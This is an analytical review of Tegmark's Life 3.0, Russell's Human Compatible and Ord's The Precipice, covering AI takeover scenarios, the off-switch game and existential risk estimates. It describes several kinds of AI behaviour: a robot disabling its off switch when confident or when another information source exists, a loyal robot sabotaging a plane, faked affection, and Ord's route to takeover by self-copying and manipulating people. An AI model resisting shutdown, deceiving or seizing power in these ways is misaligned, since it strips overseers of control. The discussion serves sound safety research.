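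The team keeps the main system off the internet and runs its smaller programs inside a simulated computer, which it wipes after every task. Computer games would earn more than films, but a game runs on the customer's computer, and code that Prometheus wrote might spread from there. The team therefore sells animated films and series, which people only watch. Three months after opening, its media company takes in over $100 million a day. In the story, the plots are cleverer than Hollywood's, but a studio that releases dozens of new series a month at almost no production cost could probably grow very large with average plots.

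Prometheus also writes research reports, and engineers build what they describe, believing that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years the engineers have better computer hardware than the world has ever seen. Companies that the team secretly owns sell a battery that stores twice the energy in half the mass and a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Human research takes years because so much of it is trial and error, and thinking faster would not remove the wait for experiments. Prometheus must therefore be able to predict many of their results, on a scale that no human scientist can match.

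The team gains political power through the news. It opens free channels without advertising, hires excellent reporters and accepts the losses, which takes money more than genius. About two years after the launch, the team moves from winning viewers' trust to persuading them. Prometheus also designs sequences of educational videos, each of which shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next. Parties that campaign for democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders win repeated landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. They succeed partly because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so the team's companies can win their votes by giving away a modest share of the profits. But every opponent's response also fails, as if Prometheus had planned for it, and that does require superhuman strategy. In the end a charitable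 alliance that the companies fund takes over the work of governments and becomes a world government.

Secrecy may be the hardest requirement. The team has to hide the source of one of the world's largest media businesses for years, even though its lawyers know who owns what. Hanson points out that no other group in the scenario is remotely close to building a rival. After a takeoff lasting days, the takeover takes years, so a competitor who made the same discovery six months later would still have time to interfere, unless the team found out and stopped it.

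The machine, Prometheus, never rebels in the story, though Impett notes that Tegmark thinks it would be bound to escape eventually. A few unelected people end up ruling the world and believe they are doing good. Successfully controlling a superintelligence could thus produce a dictatorship, which Bostrom's methods of boxing and monitoring would do nothing to prevent.

### How likely is the sudden leap?

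Hanson's main complaint is that Tegmark assumes the events of that Friday instead of arguing for them. They require a simple, undiscovered design that improves a machine's general intelligence, so it can then learn any particular skill from modest amounts of data. People don't learn like this. Students mostly acquire specific skills, and many can't apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has also tended to advance gradually, with small gaps between competitors, and Tegmark himself describes AI up to 2017 as "fairly steady progress".

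Tegmark argues that progress will change character once AI can design AI, a threshold much like Bostrom's crossover. He also suspects that there are simpler designs for a mind than the brain, because evolution could use only designs that assemble and repair themselves and save energy. This is a fair reason to think that there are easier ways to build a mind, but not that one small team would do it in an afternoon. Tegmark also discusses slower takeoffs and worlds with several competing AIs, and advises humility about all such forecasts. But this humility doesn't make the story more plausible, because not knowing how AI will develop is no reason to favour one detailed account of it.

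Tegmark also makes an argument that does not depend on the leap. People learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing extinguishers and fire brigades, but when a single accident could do more harm than a technology's total benefits, they have to prevent the first one. Hanson is unconvinced that technology in general is moving toward such accidents, and says that excessive precaution has arguably killed nuclear power.

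Tegmark is less confident than Bostrom that an AI would protect its original goals. He notes that children outgrow their goals, and he sees hints that a tendency to change goals may increase with intelligence. Evolution shaped people to replicate, yet they use birth control, because they act on feelings that once served replication but need not serve it now. By analogy, a machine could understand its designers' purpose perfectly and ignore it. If so, giving a young AI the right goals would not be enough. Tegmark admits that nobody knows how to guarantee that a self-improving AI keeps its goals, or whether such a guarantee is possible.

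### Twelve futures

The fifth chapter describes twelve possible outcomes over the next ten thousand years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a guide that the Future of Life Institute published with the book, briefly summarizes each. Some of the losses in the last column, such as the end of technological progress under the gatekeeper, come directly from Conn, and others are inferences from the summaries. "Uploads" are emulated human minds.

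| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? | What is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | Humans' place as the most capable beings |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | The AI, openly | Self-government |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads together | Private property |
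| Gatekeeper | Yes, and it prevents a second | Yes | Humans, except where the AI blocks a rival | Further technological progress |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | The AI, in hiding | Control of human destiny, though not the feeling of it |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The humans who confine it | The AI's freedom, and safety if its owners are bad |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | The AI | Humanity |
| Descendants | Yes | No | The AIs | Humanity, with the last generation's blessing |
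| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | The AI | Freedom and dignity |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state | Privacy and freedom of research |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans living much as the Amish do | Modern technology |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody | Humanity |

The egalitarian utopia is among the worlds without superintelligence because nobody there has an incentive to build one, according to the consultancy Innovation Vista's summary of the chapter.

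The scenarios help expose disagreements about ends. Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether the descendants scenario is a triumph or a disaster. Tegmark thinks it is remarkably similar to the conquerors scenario, differing only in how the machines treat the last humans, and he warns that affectionate robot children might be faking their affection. Hanson jokes that his own children have never proved their loyalty to his values either. The scenarios also test the idea of existential risk. Everyone might live comfortably in the gatekeeper scenario, but anyone who thinks most of humanity's potential lies in future technology would have to call it an existential catastrophe.

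The list can't show how likely each outcome is. Humanity dies out in three of the twelve futures, but that doesn't make the chance of extinction one in four. If Tegmark had split the conquerors scenario into three according to how the machine kills people, humanity would die out in five of fourteen futures, or 36 per cent, even though the evidence would be the same.

The scenarios also don't cover every possibility. Tegmark said in a Future of Life Institute interview that he had a lot of fun brainstorming them, and that people need positive visions because they tend to dwell on gloomy ones. Brainstorming offers no check for gaps, and the scenarios omit at least one possibility, that people try to build superintelligence and simply fail. None of the four worlds without superintelligence comes about this way. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) include plateaus in capability among the paths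 they explore in *Advanced AI*. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertainties and combines the possible values of each. This makes a missing combination easier to notice, though it can't reveal an uncertainty that nobody listed.

One scenario can also turn into another. Tegmark suggests that if competing groups each held an enslaved superintelligence, one group might strike first, and the war could leave only one enslaved god.

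### What readers chose, and what Tegmark's institute wants

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives running results from the first 14,866 respondents to a public survey. The survey asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) states that the survey "drew" over 50,000 people, but that figure may include visitors who answered nothing.

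The survey results describe an interested audience and can't be taken as public opinion. The 14,866 respondents were not a random sample, which would have had a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. They were people who had found the institute's website, many presumably because of the book, and cared enough to answer. If the public were evenly split on superintelligence but supporters were twice as likely to take part, the survey would show 67 per cent in favour, however many people answered. Visitors could also see earlier answers before giving their own.

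The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a later, broader national survey of 2,000 American adults, three-quarters of whom wanted strong regulation of AI development. The survey is better evidence about Americans than the earlier sample, although the institute campaigns for such regulation.

In 2017 Tegmark left the choice of future to his readers, but his institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces the campaign, with signatures from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and from figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios shows democracies agreeing on a ban and keeping their freedoms. Only the scenario called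 1984 involves a government ban on AI research, and there the government is a surveillance state.

### The reviews

Stuart Russell reviewed the book for Nature and wrote that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise, that decisions made now may determine whether life flourishes for billions of years. He concluded that the book is "far from the last word on AI and the future" but offers a fascinating glimpse of the thinking required, a verdict Penguin Random House quotes on its page for the book. Russell was well qualified to judge the book but hardly detached, since he and Tegmark's institute released a film against autonomous weapons that autumn.

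The publisher's page quotes Publishers Weekly calling the book "exhilarating" but omits the magazine's objection that Tegmark urges research on controlling superintelligent machines while conceding that control will be almost impossible. The two positions are compatible, since a slim chance of success may still be worth pursuing, but they are in tension with his cheerful invitation to choose a future.

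Physicists and science writers generally reviewed *Life 3.0* favourably. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review in Physics Today, finds Tegmark's warning persuasive. Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, says readers of Bostrom will recognise some of the material but finds plenty that is new. Falk also discusses a chapter on nearer problems, where Tegmark considers robot judges. They might be quicker and fairer than human judges, but they could absorb prejudice from their data, and a convicted defendant deserves a better explanation than that a system learned from many examples.

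Impett is much harsher, complaining that the book contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine learning works, and even less about its role in the economy. Hanson finds a similar gap in Tegmark's proposal of a universal basic income as a remedy for mass unemployment. Tegmark does not discuss which level of government would pay, which matters because if AI concentrates wealth in a few places, a government elsewhere may have nothing to tax.

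In *When Machines Run Amok*, a Wall Street Journal review of *Life 3.0*, Rose (2017) reports that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligence running amok, but that it had gained credence in recent years, partly thanks to Tegmark. Rose thought it noble but naive to ask the public to choose its future on a website full of promotional material for the book.

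## Human Compatible and machines that are unsure what people want

Tegmark admitted that nobody knew how to make a self-improving AI keep the goals its designers gave it. Russell's answer in *Human Compatible* (2019) is that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals.

### What is wrong with the standard model

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the way researchers have built AI since the 1950s. People specify an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere people can rarely write down everything they care about, and a machine that optimises only what they specified will often push whatever they left out to an extreme. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible might find it doing 180 miles per hour. If she adds that it must obey the speed limit, it brakes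 as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic. Engineers can find most such omissions in a car by testing it, but they could not simulate a superintelligence acting on the whole world, or try again if it went wrong.

Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. In his modern version, a machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Bostrom had called the same failure perverse instantiation. Russell adds a case that he believes has already happened, in which social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, often by making them more extreme. He shows that such an algorithm has an incentive to change people, but he does not establish his much larger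 claim that the consequences include a resurgence of fascism.

The gorilla problem is whether people can keep control in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas did not design humans, and Russell's remedy depends on that difference. In 2019 he rejected a ban on general-purpose AI because he thought the technology was too valuable and nobody could say in advance which equations to prohibit. He wanted to change how the machines are designed instead. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts his diagnosis because she thinks general intelligence would come with common sense.

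### Three principles

Russell proposes three principles for beneficial machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

The first principle was already on Russell's (2017) slides for a talk that January. The principles are guidance for researchers, unlike Asimov's laws, which robots were supposed to follow. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. If someone could watch two films, each showing a whole life she might lead, she would prefer the life she then chose.

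Critics often ask whose values Russell wants to put into the machine. He replies that it should predict what each person wants, without adopting anyone's values as its own. A machine that sees an official take bribes to pay his children's university fees should learn that he badly wants them to have an education, and look for an honest way to help. The idea resembles Bostrom's sealed envelope, with human preferences as the contents, but Russell says more than Bostrom about how a machine could learn them.

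### Learning preferences from behaviour

Reinforcement learning can't begin until someone supplies a reward. In the late 1990s Russell was trying to help biologists model how insects move, but nobody knew what reward a cockroach was maximising. He realised he had the problem backwards, because they could already see the behaviour and wanted to find the reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

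The machine begins with a probability for each possible reward and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose Robbie, Russell's imaginary robot, thinks it equally likely that his owner Harriet loves aisle seats or doesn't mind where she sits. Someone who loved them would check the seat map 80 per cent of the time, and someone indifferent 20 per cent of the time. When Harriet accepts a window seat without checking, the probability that she loves aisle seats falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The computer scientist Pieter Abbeel used inverse reinforcement learning to teach model helicopters aerobatics. His program inferred what expert pilots were trying to do and flew better than they did, because it did not copy their small mistakes.

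The method has two limitations as a basis for an assistant. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot watching Harriet drink coffee may learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make her some. The second is that the method assumes Harriet acts as if she were alone, but people act differently when someone is learning from them. A surgeon with a student in the room, for example, slows down, explains and points out mistakes.

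An assistance game includes both parties. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what the reward depends on. At each step *t* the world is in a state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ and the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ. Their shared aim is to maximise

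E[ Σ γ^(*t*−1) × R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) ]

Here R is the reward and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. θ stands for the human's preferences, which the robot can't see. Because the robot's score depends on θ, it gains by learning about θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot.

Russell's paperclip game shows how such teaching arises. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet, but Robbie doesn't know how much she values each. Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would then respond with 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. She therefore gives up ten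 cents now to send a more accurate signal. One of each is her best choice whenever she values paperclips at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. This code follows from the solution to the game and isn't programmed into either player.

### The off-switch game

Russell condenses Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and its off switch into the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks what a robot would do if it were unsure of its objective.

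*Human Compatible* gives an example with numbers. Robbie is considering booking Harriet an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He has three options:

- He can book it at once. The average of the range is +10, so this is worth +10.
- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can tell Harriet his plan and let her switch him off if she dislikes it. There is a 40 per cent chance that the value is negative, in which case she stops him and the result is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is positive, and it then averages +30. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18.

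Robbie does best by letting Harriet switch him off. The advantage is 8 points, which is the expected harm she would prevent (a 40 per cent chance of an average loss of 20). If consulting her took more than 8 points' worth of her time, he would go ahead without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need to value obedience, because it treats the human's decision as information about what it is trying to achieve. A lightning strike that might disable the robot carries no such information, so the robot would still have reason to install a lightning rod.

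Real people make mistakes. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. She then approves a good booking with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 18 − 26*e*

This falls below the +10 for acting at once when *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Robbie would then act without consulting her, because he estimates that doing so would serve her better.

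The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. If Harriet tossed a coin whenever the hotel's value lay between −10 and +10 and otherwise chose correctly, she would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, but deferring to her would still be worth 17.5. If the same error rate were spread evenly over all decisions, deferring would be worth 15.4. Poor judgement about important decisions therefore weakens a machine's reason to let people switch it off much more than occasional carelessness about trivial ones.

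Russell accepts that a robot should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car carrying only a two-year-old should not let the child turn it off on a motorway. But a superintelligence might reasonably conclude that no adult is competent to turn it off either.

### When the uncertainty runs out

Robbie defers because he is unsure, but he is also supposed to learn. In the table, the hotel's average value stays at +10 while the range he considers possible narrows.

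| Range Robbie considers possible | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which he stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to +40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, Robbie is sure that Harriet won't dislike the hotel, so even a tiny chance that she will press the switch by mistake is a reason to disable the switch.

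Russell agrees that a machine may eventually stop deferring, and distinguishes two cases. In the first, Robbie initially gave some probability to Harriet's true preferences. He becomes more accurate as he becomes more certain, so by the time he stops asking, he does what she would have done. In the second, he ruled out her true preferences from the beginning. If he is sure that she values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and the truth is 12 cents, he will eventually become certain that she values them at 25 cents. He then behaves like the old machines, pursuing a fixed objective that is wrong.

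This is a fair account of the two cases, but Harriet may be unable to tell them apart, because in both she faces a confident machine that no longer listens. Even in the benign case, the robot's perfect knowledge of her preferences is no reason for it to stop listening to her about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot that knows exactly what someone wants may still lack a fact that she has, and choose a plan she knows to be disastrous.

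Designers can't just make the machine permanently unsure what people want. A robot that ignores what it learns still lets people switch it off, but it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

They also name an important limitation of the model: Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information. If he could disable the switch, read her diary and learn exactly what she thinks of the hotel, that plan would be worth 18. Deferring to a Harriet who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 15.4, so he would disable the switch. A superintelligence with access to the internet would likewise have many other sources of information about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions on which deference depends: the machine has no other way to learn the human's wishes, its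 uncertainty is well calibrated, and her decisions are a good guide to those wishes.

### A wrong model of the person

Russell's solution to false certainty is never to rule out any logically possible preference, though he admits this is hard. Suppose Robbie the robot has a long list of Harriet's environmental concerns, including sea level and rainfall, but the list omits the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange slightly improves everything on the list, Robbie will do it. Russell wants machines to infer from people's otherwise puzzling decisions that something is missing from the list, but in 2019 he knew of no working example. Russell (2022) adds in *If We Succeed* that a robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. This would protect the sky's colour only if the robot suspected that it might matter.

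The third principle also requires a model of how preferences lead to actions. When Lee Sedol lost to the Go program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A robot that assumed he was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. It has to know how people think in order to separate what they want from their mistakes. Russell compares the rational human in his proofs to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineering textbook, but says his assumption is probably worse because people are not even close to rational.

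Later papers analyse what happens when the human is not perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The 31 per cent threshold shows that uncertainty alone is not sufficient. A designer can use these results to identify which conditions to meet, but not to check whether a given machine's model of people meets them.

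### Many people, and people who change

Russell rejects the simplest way to handle conflicting preferences, which is for each machine to serve its owner. In his example, Harriet has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot delays the secretary-general's plane by causing a computer malfunction. He argues that making owners legally liable wouldn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently clever robot would avoid getting caught. Robin Hanson, who had also reviewed Tegmark's book, objects in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, to Russell's insistence that society can't allow loyal AI.

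Russell prefers machines that give equal weight to everyone's preferences. He draws on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone acting for a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem assumes that the members all hold the same beliefs about the world. If they don't, a plan that all of them accept in advance has to shift weight over time towards those whose predictions come true. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain and wants to see a film, while Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance and wants to go to the beach. Both will accept a plan to see the film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. If it rains, Alice's preferences then count nine times as much as Bob's.

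Some people want others to suffer. Harsanyi would exclude such preferences, and Russell is inclined to agree. Russell also considers ignoring envy and pride, but worries that self-respect may depend on them. These positions are reasonable, but they weaken his reply to the question of whose values go into the machine. Someone has to choose the weights and decide which preferences to exclude, and observing behaviour can't settle either question.

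People's preferences also change, and a machine can influence them. Persuading Harriet to like a bad hotel may be easier than finding a good one. This would also undermine the off-switch game, because her approval would no longer be evidence of what she wanted before the robot spoke to her. Russell thinks forbidding machines to affect preferences is impossible, since any useful assistant affects its user. He suggests that machines learn which kinds of change people accept, such as those from travel or exposure to many moral traditions, but concedes that people will disagree about which these are. In 2022 he was still asking whether a machine should serve a person's current preferences, the ones she would have in 2035 or some average of the two. He treats these questions as open research problems.

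### Building one

For years nobody could solve assistance games of a realistic size, because the robot has to plan for both everything it might learn about the person and everything that might happen in the world. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a method that cut the computation by an exponential factor, but the games it could solve were still small. In one early practical success, a self-driving car at a four-way stop found that reversing slightly would signal a human driver to go first, though nobody had programmed the signal.

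In his 2022 essay, Russell expected the field to move away from large neural networks trained end to end and towards modular systems based on logic and probability, which could more easily represent uncertainty about what people want. Developers instead built assistants by training large language models to produce answers that people rate highly. Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on 28 September 2023, updated with a new afterword, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023).

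The most substantial attempt to build Russell's kind of assistant with deep learning is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote. The assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed while still guessing were wrong and lost it points. The team therefore trained a network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and the assistant used those predictions to search ahead.

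In simulation, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They were impressed that the new assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they had removed one or two. These results are good evidence that assistance games can scale and that the assistant learns from correction. They provide little evidence about control, because each house had a fixed plan, there was one player, and the assistant had no off switch to protect. The team also did not compare the assistant with a system trained on human ratings, which would have been difficult to adapt to the game.

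Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the task was done. Fooling the user would gain the assistant nothing unless it also fooled the judge. This setup would encourage the assistant to ask questions when a request was unclear, but the assistant could also learn to exploit any error the judge made consistently.

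Two studies from July 2026 show that the computation remains hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods that guarantee about 63 per cent of the best achievable result when a human and an assistant interact repeatedly. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves the game exactly, but only for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

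A deeper obstacle is that engineers have no reliable way to give a trained network a particular objective, or uncertainty about one. Russell saw part of this problem in 2019, when he asked whether AlphaGo really wants to win at Go, since it plays more or less at random once it calculates that it has lost. He concluded that reasoning from "suppose that robot R has purpose P" is useful for intuition but can't produce theorems about real machines. The same limit applies to his own proofs, which assume a machine that already has the first principle as its objective. A network trained to be helpful might have acquired a different one.

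Other researchers doubt that uncertainty is the only route to a machine that accepts being switched off. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such an agent would have no reason to resist the switch even if it were certain of its goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with uncertainty about goals. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game and requires that the robot neither block the switch nor cause someone to press it.

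Even a working design would help only if people used it. Russell expects commercial pressure to encourage this, because a household robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the whole industry. He is less hopeful about stopping someone who deliberately builds an unsafe system, given how badly the world has dealt with malicious software. He also fears that people will hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. The machines might advise against this dependence, but people could overrule them.

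## The Precipice and its one-in-ten estimate

Russell's book is about keeping control of advanced machines. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares losing control of them with every other way humanity might destroy its own future. Ord previously worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members have pledged over $1 billion to charity. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said the book was inspired by hope for what people might achieve if they get through the present period.

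### Why the worst case matters so much

Ord's moral argument builds on Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second was many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. Ord adds that extinction would betray what earlier generations built and would be a terrible harm to people alive at the time. So a reader who gives little weight to unborn people can still accept that extinction would be exceptionally bad, though perhaps not that preventing it outweighs everything else.

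Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. For an approaching asteroid, that moment would be the last chance to deflect it or store enough food. With AI, it would be the point after which people could no longer regain control.

Ord thinks the risk is high because humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise. He also thinks the risk can't stay this high for long. At one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is only about 16 per cent, so people will either reduce the risk or fall victim to it.

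### The table of risks

Ord has good evidence that natural risks are small. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out each century, the probability of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. The same method gives much weaker limits for newer dangers, because the record is shorter. Cities and writing have existed for about 50 centuries, which limits the risk of losing civilisation to about 2 per cent per century. Industrial society has existed for only two centuries, which gives a limit of 50 per cent. Humans have no record of living alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

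His estimates for the next hundred years are as follows.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
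| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The low figures for nuclear war and climate change cover only outcomes from which humanity never recovers. Ord thinks disasters that kill billions are far more likely, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

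If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives an 82.2 per cent chance of escaping them all. The total risk is therefore 17.8 per cent, close to Ord's one in six. Without AI the total would be 8.7 per cent, so AI roughly doubles it. Most of the non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories. Counting only AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, the risk is 13.2 per cent with AI and 3.5 per cent without it. Tripling the estimate for nuclear war would raise the full total by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas tripling the one for AI would raise it to 36 per cent.

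Treating these risks as independent is a simplification. Ord thinks that wars between great powers would make several of them worse, and that such wars account for more than a percentage point of the total risk.

For the total, Ord also assumes that people will respond to the danger. He puts the risk at about one in three if humanity mostly keeps ignoring it, and expects near misses and visible advances in technology to prompt enough action to halve that figure.

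### Where the one in ten comes from

Ord explained his figure for AI to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two probabilities. He gives a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they do, they will lose control of their future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The result is sensitive to both numbers.

| Chance of creating it | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance | 50% chance |
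|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |

The first factor has some outside support. Ord said that 50 per cent matched surveys of both AI experts and the public, and that anyone with a very different number should explain why. The second depends much more on his own judgement. He argues from humans' dominance over other animals, as Russell does in the gorilla problem, and from instrumental convergence. He also notes that the people trying to align AI find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Their pessimism is relevant but may be unrepresentative, since people who think alignment is easy have less reason to work on it.

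One objection is that nobody would switch on a machine with a 20 per cent chance of ruining the future. Ord answers that states built nuclear arsenals despite the danger, and partly because of it. He also expects people to disagree about the risk. If developers' estimates range from 2 to 50 per cent, those who say 2 per cent are the most likely to go ahead, even if they are wrong.

Ord describes how an AI could take over without robots. It copies itself onto millions of poorly secured computers, then pays, threatens or persuades people to act for it until it has the power of a state. As precedents, he cites Hitler and Stalin, who each began with the power of one person and gained most of their power by manipulating others. Ord allows that the AI might keep people alive because they were interesting or useful to it, but he would still call this an existential catastrophe if they could never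 again decide their own future.

It is less clear what else the estimate covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord concentrates on a machine that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. If the one in ten leaves out those last two scenarios, his overall estimate for AI should be higher.

### What a personal probability can tell us

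Ord's one in ten is a degree of belief, unlike his asteroid figure, which starts from astronomers' counts of large objects and calculations of their orbits. He says he published numbers because a word like "serious" could describe a risk of one in a million or one in ten. He does not expect readers who follow his reasoning to arrive at the same figures. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even this range as surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

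Ord describes the figure as an average over possibilities he can't tell apart. Suppose he thought there was a one-in-five chance that alignment was very hard, making the risk 45 per cent, and a four-in-five chance that it was fairly easy, making the risk 1.25 per cent. The average would be 10 per cent, with nine points coming from the less likely possibility. Evidence about how hard alignment is could then raise or lower the estimate substantially.

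The passage of time would be a poor test of such estimates. If one forecaster says 10 per cent and another says 2 per cent, a century without catastrophe favours the second by a ratio of only 98 to 90. A catastrophe would favour the first by five to one, but there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. A forecaster's record on other questions cannot settle the matter either, because most such records cover a few years at most. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that accuracy falls quickly as the horizon lengthens and that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field.

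With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Ord rejects the sceptical approach of starting near zero until someone proves that AI is dangerous. He says this rule helps science avoid false discoveries but is a bad way to decide what to believe. If a machine replaces humans as the most intelligent thing on Earth, he sees no reason to begin by assuming that humans will stay in charge. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, objected that this could justify worrying about anything poorly understood. Ord agreed that ignorance alone is not enough, and said he would be much less concerned without the comparison with human dominance and the arguments about machines' incentives. The reliability of his estimate therefore depends on those arguments, which are largely Bostrom's.

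Ord doesn't think much depends on the exact figure. He said that someone who put the risk at 2 per cent would not be very far from his view and should do much the same things about it.

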